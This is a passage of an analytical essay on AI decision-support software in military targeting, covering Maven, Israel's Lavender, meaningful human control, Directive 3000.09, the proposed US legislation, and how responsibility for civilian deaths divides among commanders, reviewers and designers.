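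Even when the military admits a death, it may not be able to determine whether AI was involved. In February 2024, American aircraft struck sites in Iraq. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the military had said so about particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted killing Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command, despite Moore's statement, later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the strikes. Without a record of whether AI was used in each strike, even the Pentagon can't properly carry out a study like the one on Somalia.

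### Better data and faster checks

There is a serious case that this kind of software can save civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was "critical" to protecting them, but Palantir sells the system, so its claim is weak evidence. Manson, a better source, said in an interview reproduced on techyes.pages.dev that many of the military operators behind Maven wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, although the military also meant it for choosing targets from early on.

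The Minab strike is itself an argument for better software. Satellite images that the planners didn't use contained the information that would have saved the school. A program could compare every entry in a target database with the latest images and flag any site where a wall or a playground had appeared. People would take weeks to do that for 13,000 targets. If 1 per cent of the entries, or 130, were dangerously out of date, a program that caught 80 per cent of them would leave 26 for people to find.

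Speed can also help, depending on how commanders use it. For example, a staff with 1,000 working hours a day that spends ten hours preparing each target can prepare 100 a day. If software cuts the preparation to one hour, the staff can prepare 1,000 targets a day, or it can still prepare 100 and spend an extra nine hours checking each one. Kurilla described the gain in terms of more strikes, and the reported total for Iran suggests that commanders used much of it to strike more targets.

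Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that AI "is only as good as the data it can draw on". A program that compared target entries with new pictures would at least improve the data. It would also raise false alarms, perhaps hundreds across 13,000 sites, and an analyst would have to check each one before the aircraft took off.

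## Whether a standing allowance counts as human control

The Israeli military and the Pentagon both say that when they use targeting software, a person still makes the decision to strike. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much that person must know and do to really be the one deciding. Campaigners, officials and philosophers have argued about this since 2013 under the name "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must have enough information, time and authority over a use of force for the decision to be theirs.

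### What the standard requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons. Its argument began with two cases that it expected nearly everyone to reject: a machine that kills with no human involvement, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding why. The group concluded that the user needs accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to step in.

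In 2015 Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the West Point experiment, proposed a similar test. It would require operators to make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a properly tested weapon.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven went further, building on an account of control by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that account, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons, one that would have led to a different action if there had been good reason for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to a whole system of people and machines. They argued that the system's behaviour should change with the morally relevant facts, and that the outcome should be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their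 own responsibility for what it does.

Together, these accounts give four requirements for human control, though no treaty has established a definitive list: information, time, authority to refuse, and a system that responds to the relevant reasons.

### Twenty seconds on a man's voice

B., the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name, had very little information. He could tell from a voice that the person was male, but his orders didn't require him to look at the data behind the rating. More time would have helped only if he had used it to examine evidence.

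The approving officer's authority is harder to judge. He could reject a target who was a woman, but he was supposed to treat Lavender's rating much like an order, and no officer described what happened to anyone who rejected a man because the evidence seemed weak. One officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system without asking anyone, so officers seem to have had more freedom to add names than to remove them.

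One way to test the fourth requirement is to change one fact at a time and ask whether the approval would change. It would change if the suspect were a woman, or if the expected deaths rose from 14 to 16 under an allowance of 15. The approval would stay the same if the man were a driver instead of a squad leader, or had only inherited a fighter's phone. The procedure therefore responded to two of these facts, and one of them, the suspect's sex, is almost no evidence of whether he is a fighter.

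All of this assumes that B. described the procedure accurately. The Israeli military says that an analyst examines each target and a commander weighs each strike, which would satisfy most versions of the standard. The harder question, whether a standing allowance counts as human control, arises only if the officers' account is correct.

### The case that people decided by rule

If the officers are right, people still chose the casualty allowance, the score threshold and the check on the target's sex, and someone with authority could have chosen differently. Armies have long worked this way. A general orders his gunners to fire on anything that crosses a river after dark, and nobody thinks he has lost control of the guns just because he doesn't approve each shell.

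Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory gives this argument some support, because it doesn't require the last person in the chain to be in control. A strike could be traced to a commander who understood Lavender's error rate and accepted responsibility for the results, while B.'s role was little more than clerical.

Commanders can also revise a standing allowance in response to reasons, though more slowly than they could by judging each strike. The Israeli army lowered the allowance from 15 to 5 and later raised it again. Commanders exercise control over the campaign when they change the number because bombs are running short or too many civilians are dying.

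A rule may be better than the judgement of someone who is tired or grieving, as B. argued in defence of Lavender. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI systems, cites Fritz's 2024 defence of the view that people should defer to decision-support software under certain conditions. If the software is right nine times in ten and the reviewer is right less often, overruling it will add mistakes.

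### The case that nobody decided

The last argument depends on counting all mistakes as equal. Suppose software marks 1,000 people as militants and is right about 900. A reviewer judges each file independently and, like the West Point cadets in practice, is right 77 per cent of the time. He wrongly rejects 207 real militants and wrongly approves 23 of the 100 others, so the total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 230. But the number of people wrongly approved for killing falls from 100 to 23. Wrongful approvals are worse because killing a family can't be undone, whereas an army can often reconsider a militant it rejected.

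The more basic objection is that no one in this process had to judge whether each strike was proportionate. The commander who set the allowance at 15 couldn't compare military value with civilian harm for a particular house, because he didn't know whose house it would be. B. knew the target's name, but he had no duty to make that comparison.

In the river example, the general has reason to think that almost anyone crossing at night is an enemy soldier, and a gunner who sees a column of refugees can hold his fire and report it. The staff who approved strikes on junior suspects had no such view of the target. A minefield is a closer comparison, because people choose the place and the type of mine but nobody checks who steps on one. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines for roughly that reason.

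It is also unclear whether anyone chose the Israeli procedure as a whole. The allowance came before the army adopted Lavender's lists, and the army lowered the score thresholds and shortened the checks piecemeal. Two sources described a decision to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior man on Lavender's list, so some commanders may have considered the allowance and the list together. But accepting 15 deaths per target for a list that was 90 per cent accurate does not imply accepting them for a longer, less accurate list.

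Approved targets didn't necessarily get a closer look afterward, either. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes another Israeli program, Fire Factory, which uses data on approved targets to calculate bomb loads, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. It is unclear how much the army relied on it that autumn.

The two cases are partly about different things. Commanders did control the policy, including how many civilians each strike was allowed to kill and what sort of man could be targeted. But the law requires a judgement about each strike, and on the officers' account nobody controlled individual strikes in the sense the standard requires.

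### Two strikes under an allowance of 15

Suppose two men are at home, each with nine civilians, and the allowance is 15. The first leads a rocket crew that is due to fire in the morning. A drone filmed him at the launcher yesterday, and two independent sources have named him. The second has a high rating because of the contacts on his phone. At most, he is a militant who drives supplies once a week. Nobody has noticed that his phone used to belong to someone else.

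The last row below applies the earlier formula for civilians killed per militant. The probabilities are invented.

| | Rocket-crew leader | Man with the second-hand phone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he is a militant | 98 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Loss to the enemy if he is | A rocket attack in the morning | A part-time driver |
| Expected bystander deaths | 9 | 9 |
| Check that he is male | Passes | Passes |
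| Allowance of 15 | Passes | Passes |
| Civilians killed per militant killed | 9.2 | 15.7 |

A commander could defend the first strike, though a careful one would ask whether he could hit the launcher instead or catch the man on the road. The second strike is very hard to defend, yet both get the same answer in 20 seconds.

Adjusting the estimate or the allowance doesn't help much. If the estimate included the 40 per cent chance that the second man is himself a civilian, it would rise from 9 to 9.4, still well below the allowance of 15. Lowering the allowance to 5 would block the second strike but also the first.

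A more detailed rule would do better. An army could require two independent sources for every name, and set the allowance at 0 for anyone below the leader of a crew. The first strike would pass and the second would fail, without any officer weighing them. This supports control by rule, and it suggests that much of the fault in the Israeli procedure was how little information it used. But somebody would have to find out the second man's rank and look for a second source, which is the slow work the army had cut. And no rule covers everything. If a clinic had moved into the rocket-crew leader's ground floor that week, only a person who looked at the file and was free to refuse could stop the strike for that reason.

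### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

American law doesn't require such a person to look. According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limits on where AI may enter the process. The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or use the phrase "meaningful human control".

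Whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets depends on what counts as a weapon system. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to find potential targets, point them out to an operator or rank selected ones. So the directive covers a drone that suggests targets for its own missiles, but probably not an office program that sends a list of names to the air force, which then chooses the aircraft and the bomb.

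Rosen and Anderson-Samways also conclude, in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, that the directive doesn't extend to software that generates target recommendations. Congress has considered a bill to bring such software under the directive, which would hardly be necessary if the directive already applied. Someone could still argue that the list, the aircraft and the bomb together make one weapon system, because the directive takes its definition of the term from the Pentagon's dictionary, which leaves some room for that reading.

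Even a generous reading of the directive would have changed little for B. It doesn't apply to unguided munitions, which the Israeli officers said the army used against junior suspects. It doesn't bind Israel or, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the CIA. It requires data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that it requires training in a system's limitations and displays that operators can readily understand. A reviewer with all of these could have questioned a rating, but the directive doesn't require him to, and it sets no minimum review time.

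The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't forbid machines from choosing targets, although many people think it does. A former official whose office rewrote it says in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons. Under the current version, with some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these approvals.

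Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing a general class, such as one model of tank, isn't enough. A commander who approves strikes on all men rated above a threshold has chosen a class. If that were the only human decision, and a weapon then picked the individuals and attacked them, the directive would treat the weapon as autonomous and require the senior review. But if a reviewer first accepts each name, even in 20 seconds, an operator has on paper selected every target, and the review no longer applies. Even the least careful approval is therefore useful to an army, because it reduces the oversight the system must undergo.

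### The April 2026 doctrine

The directive governs how the Pentagon develops, approves and uses weapons. A separate publication, the joint targeting doctrine, sets out how American forces decide what to attack. In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had revised the doctrine in April without telling the public. The revised doctrine isn't classified, but the only public version dates from 2018, so Bloomberg's summary is the best account of the revision.

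A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns what may come. But the official didn't rule out the change, and B. was also in the loop. Anthropic insisted in its dispute with the Pentagon that humans should make the final decision to use force, but a 20-second approval could meet that condition too, unless someone added a requirement about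 how the person decides.

Monitoring would be a weaker safeguard than approval if it meant that strikes go ahead unless someone objects, because staff may not have time to check them all. Suppose ten reviewers spend three minutes on each name, so that together they can check 1,600 in an eight-hour day, and the software proposes 3,000. Strikes on the other 1,400 would go ahead unchecked, whereas they would have to wait if each needed approval. Bloomberg doesn't report whether the doctrine means monitoring in this sense, and there could be safeguards, such as a limit on how many actions the software may start at once.

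The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says automation is no replacement for human thinking. The doctrine includes new material on reducing civilian harm. It acknowledges that decisions made with AI raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but Bloomberg reports that it doesn't supply them.

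The guidelines could come in a new version of Directive 3000.09. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that date. Lists of suspects may not have been the main reason for the update. Senator Joni Ernst mentioned AI-driven targeting when she asked in May whether the rules were keeping pace. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", but his examples in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* were mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space.

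### What the proposed reforms would have changed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held a hearing on military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. One said that the people who approve often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. That criticism is close to the standard Article 36 had proposed, and it describes B.'s position well. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials the same month, saying that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations.

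The furthest-reaching proposal is Section 1513 of the House's annual defence bill, which would make the Pentagon revise its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions to use force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes language that expressly includes "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He argued that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how AI has reached a decision. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reported the committee's approval in June. The final bill was still unsettled in early October, when the National Law Review's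 *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* discussed another of its provisions.

According to its summary, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* requires rules on testing, human involvement, auditing and "rapid revalidation", but leaves the Pentagon to write them. A rule that a trained officer must approve each target would count as human involvement, and B. would have satisfied it. The revalidation requirement is more promising. If it applied whenever staff lowered the score threshold, they would have to draw a new sample before relying on the old figure of 90 per cent. Checking 300 names for half an hour each takes 150 hours, or less than two days for ten analysts. This check wouldn't have lengthened the 20 seconds, but it might have kept many wrong names from reaching B.

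Section 1501 of the same bill would set up a programme to report and analyse AI incidents. It would have done little in Gaza, because staff can only report mistakes they discover and, according to the officers, nobody checked whether strikes on junior suspects had killed the right man.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is more specific, and would require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and what the operators did, detailed enough for a later review. In B.'s case the record might have read "rated above threshold, male, 20 seconds". That record wouldn't have stopped the strike, but officers may take longer to decide if they know someone will read the entry, and a commander who sees thousands of such entries can't claim he was unaware of the practice.

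The bill would also require a named commander to be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". The phrase "or class of engagements" would let a general answer for all strikes on junior suspects at once, so the law would allow control by rule. The same commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". A court or an inspector might read that as a duty to consider individual strikes, but the text is ambiguous.

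Another clause might have had more effect. It would make systems require a commander's independent review before forces attack previously unauthorised targets or materially expand the set of targets. That review could have caught the officer who added 1,200 names in a day and the colleagues who lowered the threshold. Operators would also have to receive prompt information on the quality and sufficiency of the data, which might have warned B. that a rating relied on a single old phone.

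The bill's weakness is its narrow scope. Like Directive 3000.09, it covers AI that recommends targets only if the AI belongs to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, so it would probably not cover a separate program that makes strike lists. Adding the House's wording to the Senate bill would fix that.

CSIS would reach the same result by treating the software that combines data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's testing and auditing requirements would then apply to something like Lavender. But if a person still approved each name, such a system would count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, so this change alone would not have altered the 20-second approvals. Wood and colleagues also warn that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another. A test designed for a drone, such as whether it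 ends an attack within a set area, doesn't measure whether a list of names is accurate.

A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have affected B.'s approvals. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty and national laws to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Both proposals cover weapons that select and attack targets without a person, but the Israeli procedure included a person.

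Among legal scholars, Andersin comes closest to addressing the problem. She concludes that armies should take enough time to verify targets generated by an algorithm, and that commanders need to understand the software better. If enough time means enough to examine the evidence, the first recommendation would have ruled out a 20-second check. She also thinks facial recognition can help identify people, depending on the conditions, but notes that it gives only a probability and that lowering the threshold for a match produces more false matches. An army under pressure to find targets could lower that threshold as easily as it lowered Lavender's.

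None of these proposals sets a minimum of evidence for each name. A short rule could require the officer, before approving a strike, to record one piece of evidence that the man is a fighter, other than the software's rating and the data behind it, and one sentence on why killing him is worth the expected civilian deaths. The officer would also need a clear right to refuse. B. could not have met such a rule by listening to a voice. At ten minutes a name, 300 people could work through Lavender's whole list in under three days, so the main obstacle would be finding that evidence for the junior men.

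## Who answers for a strike when approval is divided

Requiring officers to write down their reasons would show who gave each approval, but that officer made only one of the decisions behind the strike. For example, suppose a baker has been using his militant brother's old phone for a month. Lavender rates him as a likely militant, and a bomb kills him, his wife and their three children. B. said second-hand phones caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

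### The decisions behind one bomb

The table combines what officers from different units described, so a real strike may not have gone through every step in this form.

| Decision | Who made it | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make junior men targets and define "operative" | The military leadership; nobody has named who later widened the definition | Most of the men were junior | Left out junior men, police and rescue workers |
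| Train Lavender | An army data science team | Whose phone habits went into the training data | Removed the civilians |
| Set the score threshold | Unit 8200's data centre, and officers short of targets | A lower threshold let in weaker matches | Kept it high |
| Fix the casualty allowance | The military leadership | The number of deaths, but not whose house | Chosen a lower number |
| Give legal clearance | Military lawyers | The policy; accounts differ on how many files they read | Refused the policy or the file |
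| Check the name | An intelligence officer such as B. | The voice was male, and about one name in ten was wrong | Looked at the raw intelligence |
| Track the phone to a house | A fairly low-ranking officer | Where the phone was | Asked who was using it |
| Approve the strike | Usually a mid-ranking officer | The casualty estimate and the allowance | Refused, or asked where the name came from |
| Drop the bomb | The air force | The address; what crews knew about the man is unclear | Checked again for civilians |

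The leadership's part is the best documented. In the full New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported that the 7 October order that let officers risk 20 civilians per strike also made the lowest-ranking fighters targets. The lawyers' part is less clear. A.'s account suggests that military lawyers cleared the high allowance as a policy, but it doesn't establish whether any of them saw a file like the baker's.

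The strike probably needed every one of these decisions. If the leadership had left junior men alone, the data team had trained Lavender differently, or the reviewer had rejected the name, the baker would have lived through the night. Dividing the work therefore left each of them with influence over the result, but it meant nobody had all the relevant knowledge.

Some units might have caught the mistake. Kingsley describes a common method in which a computer compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. If they roughly matched, the system recorded the calls and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. A baker who lived across town from his brother would not have matched, but if the two shared a house, the match would have made the mistake look more certain.

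The next safeguard was the soldier listening. At least eight officers told the Times that units differed in how much they checked. Some units accepted a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his own part in Hamas's military wing, which the baker would have had no reason to do. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough. So the baker's life could have depended on which unit handled his name.

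### What senior commanders were not told

The army's research division normally prepared daily intelligence reports that senior commanders used to review potential targets. The Washington Post found that nobody marked which findings came from an algorithm, so a commander reading a report had no sign that he should ask for the underlying data.

The military told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender. They could do that only if they knew the analyst had relied on it alone. An analyst's immediate boss might have known, or could have opened the file himself, but a general further up would have had to guess.

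The finding is limited evidence about the baker. It comes from former officials, and the Post reports it in its account of the years before the war, so the practice may have changed by October 2023. Because mid-ranking officers could approve strikes on junior suspects, those suspects may also never have appeared in a senior commander's report. The missing labels probably did more to keep the leadership from learning how much of its intelligence came from software than to affect what happened to any one junior suspect.

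Low-level analysts could once bypass their immediate superiors and warn senior commanders directly, but two former military leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". A soldier who repeatedly heard someone other than the militant on a militant's phone would have found it harder to alert a general.

In a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, Devitt (2022) argues that a misinformed person isn't to blame unless his own actions kept him uninformed. A general who read unlabelled reports every day and never asked where the findings came from is close to that exception. Gary Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the Minab school strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI behind it. A commander can't make that judgement about a source he doesn't know he is using, and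 a one-word label beside each entry would have identified the source for the general.

### What "diluted responsibility" can mean

People who say that software dilutes responsibility may mean that officers feel less responsible, that no record shows who caused a mistake, or that nobody meets the legal test for guilt. The testimony supports some of these claims much better than others.

Direct evidence about how responsible people felt comes from only a few of them. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He also told +972 and Local Call that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. But neither he nor the officer who added 1,200 names had stopped feeling responsible altogether. B. said that a strike expected to kill more than 100 civilians crossed "some red line", and the officer later thought of adding the names as a serious decision of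 his own. In the Belgian drone experiment, too, AI advice lowered people's sense of responsibility only slightly.

The evidence suggests that the army mostly lacked records that mistakes had happened, a more basic gap than the usual complaint that it has no log of who approved which name. Eleven officers involved in selecting targets told Kingsley that even the army's reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed. Nobody has shown that the approval log is missing, and a system that lets analysts click through to the data may well keep one.

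A strike on a house at the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how much such reviews could miss. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel. Two surviving brothers counted 52 relatives in the building and at least 42 dead, most of whom never entered the official toll because their bodies stayed under the rubble. Investigators can't use a log of approvals to find the person who caused a mistake if nobody knows there was one.

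The testimony is least useful for establishing guilt, because officers can describe what they knew but only a court can decide whether it amounts to a crime. It does show why a prosecution would be difficult, since a reviewer who believed the baker was a militant did not mean to kill a civilian. Devitt summarises the political scientist Neta Crawford's 2013 argument that the law sets a very high bar for proving deliberate intention because it permits some unintended civilian deaths.

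Ignorance about one man isn't ignorance about the day's work, however. Suppose B. checked 60 names in a day and each was 90 per cent likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 were right was

0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about one day in 500. On almost every such day he would approve someone who was not a militant, and the average would be six. The check for a male voice would lower that only a little. He couldn't know which six, but he and his superiors had reason to expect them. Devitt calls an action reckless if a person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it. That description fits the procedure better than "accident" does, although whether it is enough for a conviction depends on the crime and the court.

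Crawford distinguishes three kinds of civilian harm: genuine accidents, systemic harm that comes from an organisation's rules and procedures, and foreseeable deaths that commanders accept as a military necessity. The deaths of the baker's wife and children are the third kind, because the allowance covered them in advance. The baker's own death looks systemic once an investigator knows that inherited phones were the most common cause of error and that the army kept using a check that couldn't detect them, though it would look like an accident to anyone who examined only his file.

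### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in different ways to a decision in a modern state, which makes it hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the two usual solutions, which are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to blame the organisation as a whole. He preferred to judge each official by whether that official helped to cause the result and acted willingly.

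In the baker's case, the first test is easy to meet, since each decision was probably necessary. Nearly everyone has an excuse under the second. The data team did not choose the targets, the general did not know the man, and the reviewer did what his orders required.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests getting past some of these excuses by describing the failure more narrowly. Almost nobody can be held responsible for "the environmental harm from an oil spill", but someone decided to skip the usual precautions at the well. Likewise, "the baker's death" is too broad a description to be useful, because the death had so many causes. A narrower one is "nobody checked who was using the phone", which points to whoever made a male voice the only test and whoever kept that test once officers knew that phones changed hands.

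Thompson also argues that an official need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake to be responsible for it, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect and guard against them. By B.'s account, inherited phones were such a fault.

People outside the army also contribute to strikes. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that the army used a Google image database to identify and sort civilians in Gaza. A Google engineer protested that the company's systems "are trained on family photographs". Programmers who did not know about this use have a good excuse, and a stronger one than managers who learned of it and allowed it to continue.

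Thompson concedes that even after an investigator has found everyone's share, the individual faults may add up to less than the harm. His answer is to appoint someone in advance to oversee how the organisation works. For Lavender, that could have been one officer who answered for the list's error rate and could suspend the list's use. If phone tracking kept directing bombers to the wrong men, the army would have known whom to ask. Thompson admits that such a post adds another person to the process, but that person has a clearly defined duty.

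### Blaming the person nearest the machine

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator instead protects the technological system, because he takes the blame for a failure over which he had little control.

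One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which had stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Readers learned less about the design of the control room, or about managers who had let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks.

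B. was in a similar position. An inquiry looking for the last person who could easily have saved the baker would find the officer who spent 20 seconds checking the baker's voice. It might then stop without asking who had told the officer that this check was enough. Devitt expects society to punish operators in this way while the people who build and deploy the systems face little accountability.

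The comparison with Three Mile Island understates B.'s responsibility, though. The plant's operators were trying to prevent a disaster and had misleading instruments, whereas B. knew that about a tenth of the names were wrong, and there was raw intelligence he wasn't required to read. He deserves some blame for what he approved, but not for the procedure, which other people designed.

By December 2024, hardly anyone had taken the blame. Kingsley knew of only two officers the army had dismissed over the air campaign, both after a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. Nobody had faced charges. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes what happens after people notice a failure and demand someone to blame. Few strikes on junior suspects had got that far, so for those strikes the concept is still an untested prediction.

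### What a commander must prevent

Command responsibility is the legal rule that a superior can be liable for crimes his subordinates commit. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, the rule applies if he knew of a breach, or had information that should have led him to conclude that one was happening or about to happen, and if he did not take all feasible measures within his power to prevent or punish it. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but lawyers generally treat the rule as binding on every state.

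Devitt cites a 2020 article by Miller, who argued that commanders must still prevent violations by their forces when AI selects and attacks targets, and must therefore understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limitations before they use it. Miller was writing about autonomous weapons, but commanders presumably need to understand at least as much about a program that only supplies the names.

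Israeli commanders had some of the relevant information, including the result of the sample. Two American military officials said that from November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the method of estimating civilians was producing catastrophically imprecise results. That November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. Internal assessments seen by the Times recorded little or no action for at least several weeks.

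That is good evidence that commanders were warned about how many people were in the houses, but much weaker evidence that they were warned about who the targets were. None of these accounts describes a general being warned about second-hand phones. Officers also say the bombing of junior suspects was heaviest in the first weeks, before most of the warnings came.

Another obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the reviewer followed his orders and honestly believed the baker was a militant, he may have committed no crime that his commander failed to prevent. But if the procedure itself was unlawful, whoever ordered it may still be directly responsible for giving that order.

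The Israeli military's own defence also suggests that someone above B. has a case to answer. The military insists that relying solely on Lavender broke its rules. If so, the officers who told the Times that a listing was enough were describing violations in several units, and their commanders had a duty to find out and stop them. If superiors had authorised the practice, they have to justify it.

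### The case that a written number concentrates responsibility

A written allowance may make responsibility easier to find. When hundreds of officers each weigh civilian deaths for themselves, an investigator has to reconstruct what each was thinking. If the leadership sets one number for all of them, the investigator can examine that single decision, and the leaders who made it can't excuse it by pointing to a faulty file about a particular house. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made a related point to +972 Magazine, that how armies use these systems depends on "human decisions".

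This argument is right about the baker's family, because whoever set the allowance at 20 accepted in advance that four bystanders might die with a target. It is less convincing about the baker himself, because whoever set the allowance assumed that the target was a militant. The decision to rely on Lavender's list came about two weeks later, possibly from different people, and the voice check may not have been any one person's decision.

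The argument also depends on whether anyone recorded the order, and the records of the allowance are clear enough for an investigator to follow. Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The army had four levels of risk, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. The order of 7 October made the highest level standard. On 5 November the leadership required special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry.

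The decisions that put the baker on the list are less well documented. B. said his colleagues lowered the score threshold on slow days, and he mentioned no written order. His figures for the allowance, which fell from 15 to five and then rose, also don't match the dated orders. Perhaps his unit had its own limits or received some by word of mouth, in which case more people set the allowance than the documents show.

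Disclosure is much weaker, since the public learned of the 7 October order from journalists, more than 14 months after the army issued it. Kingsley attributes the order to the "military leadership" and names nobody who signed it, so whoever issued it may be identifiable only inside the army. Soldiers who said more took a risk. One of the Post's sources stayed anonymous because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

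At the end of 2024 a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating the circumstances of hundreds of strikes. The chief of staff heads the same leadership that set the allowance. A panel that examines strikes one at a time could check whether each stayed within the limit without considering whether the limit was lawful. Thompson criticised the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for a similar omission. Its members declined to blame individuals, partly to keep a politically divided commission together, and he thinks this left them unable to say clearly which jobs needed to change. He wants independent investigators who pursue individual responsibility as far as the facts allow.

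In the baker's case, they would first need to learn that he was a baker. If no one checked after the strike, the file would probably still list him as a militant unless a relative came forward and convinced the panel.
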